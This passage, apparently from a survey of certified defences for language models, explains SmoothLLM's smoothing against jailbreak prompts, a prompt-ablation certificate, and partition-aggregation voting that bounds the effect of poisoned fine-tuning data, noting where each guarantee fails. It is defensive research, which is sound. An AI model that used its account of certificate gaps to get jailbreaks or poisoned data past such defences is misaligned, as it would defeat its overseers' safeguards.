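For hostile prompts, researchers have adapted smoothing to text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If a changed copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies fail is

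Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, this is 94% for five copies and 99% for eleven. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives this formula as a certificate, on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with GCG and PAIR, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability that the attack fails, estimated from real attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for a new attack that behaves differently.

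In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) certify responses against a limited number of changes to a prompt. They keep the fixed instructions, remove random parts of the user's text, and combine the model's responses to the shortened versions. If an attacker has changed three of a prompt's 100 tokens and each version keeps ten tokens at random, about 73% of the versions contain none of the attacker's tokens.

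On Llama 3, the method lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a measured rate, not a guarantee. An attacker who rewrites the whole request can change far more tokens than the certificate covers.

For poisoned fine-tuning data, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended deep partition aggregation to text. They distinguish between preventing any change in a response and preventing a particular harmful response. Suppose 500 models vote on what an email agent should do next:

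- 200 vote to send an email.
- 179 vote to save a draft.
- 21 vote to delete the inbox.
- The other 100 votes are spread over many other actions.

An attacker could change the winning action to "save a draft" by moving 11 votes. To make "delete the inbox" win, the attacker would have to take a total of 113 votes from the two leading actions. The certificate against the harmful action is therefore much larger than the certificate for the exact response.

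Ghitu and Wicker tested this on 50,000 examples of an agent choosing between 150 tools. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights on 100 examples each. For half the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent use a particular wrong tool. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics card increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, but running them in parallel on enough cards could bring it back to 0.3 seconds.

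Longer responses are harder to certify. With 20 copies trained on human preferences, their best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens would stay unchanged if an attacker changed one example, but only about the first token if the attacker changed nine. The vote did better against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. In the case where the undefended model was most vulnerable, the vote cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, although no certificate covered that much poison.

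These certificates don't cover hostile prompts, and Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers among the open problems. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data, because all the copies start from the same pretrained model. To protect pretraining the same way, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of separate models, each on a fraction of the text.
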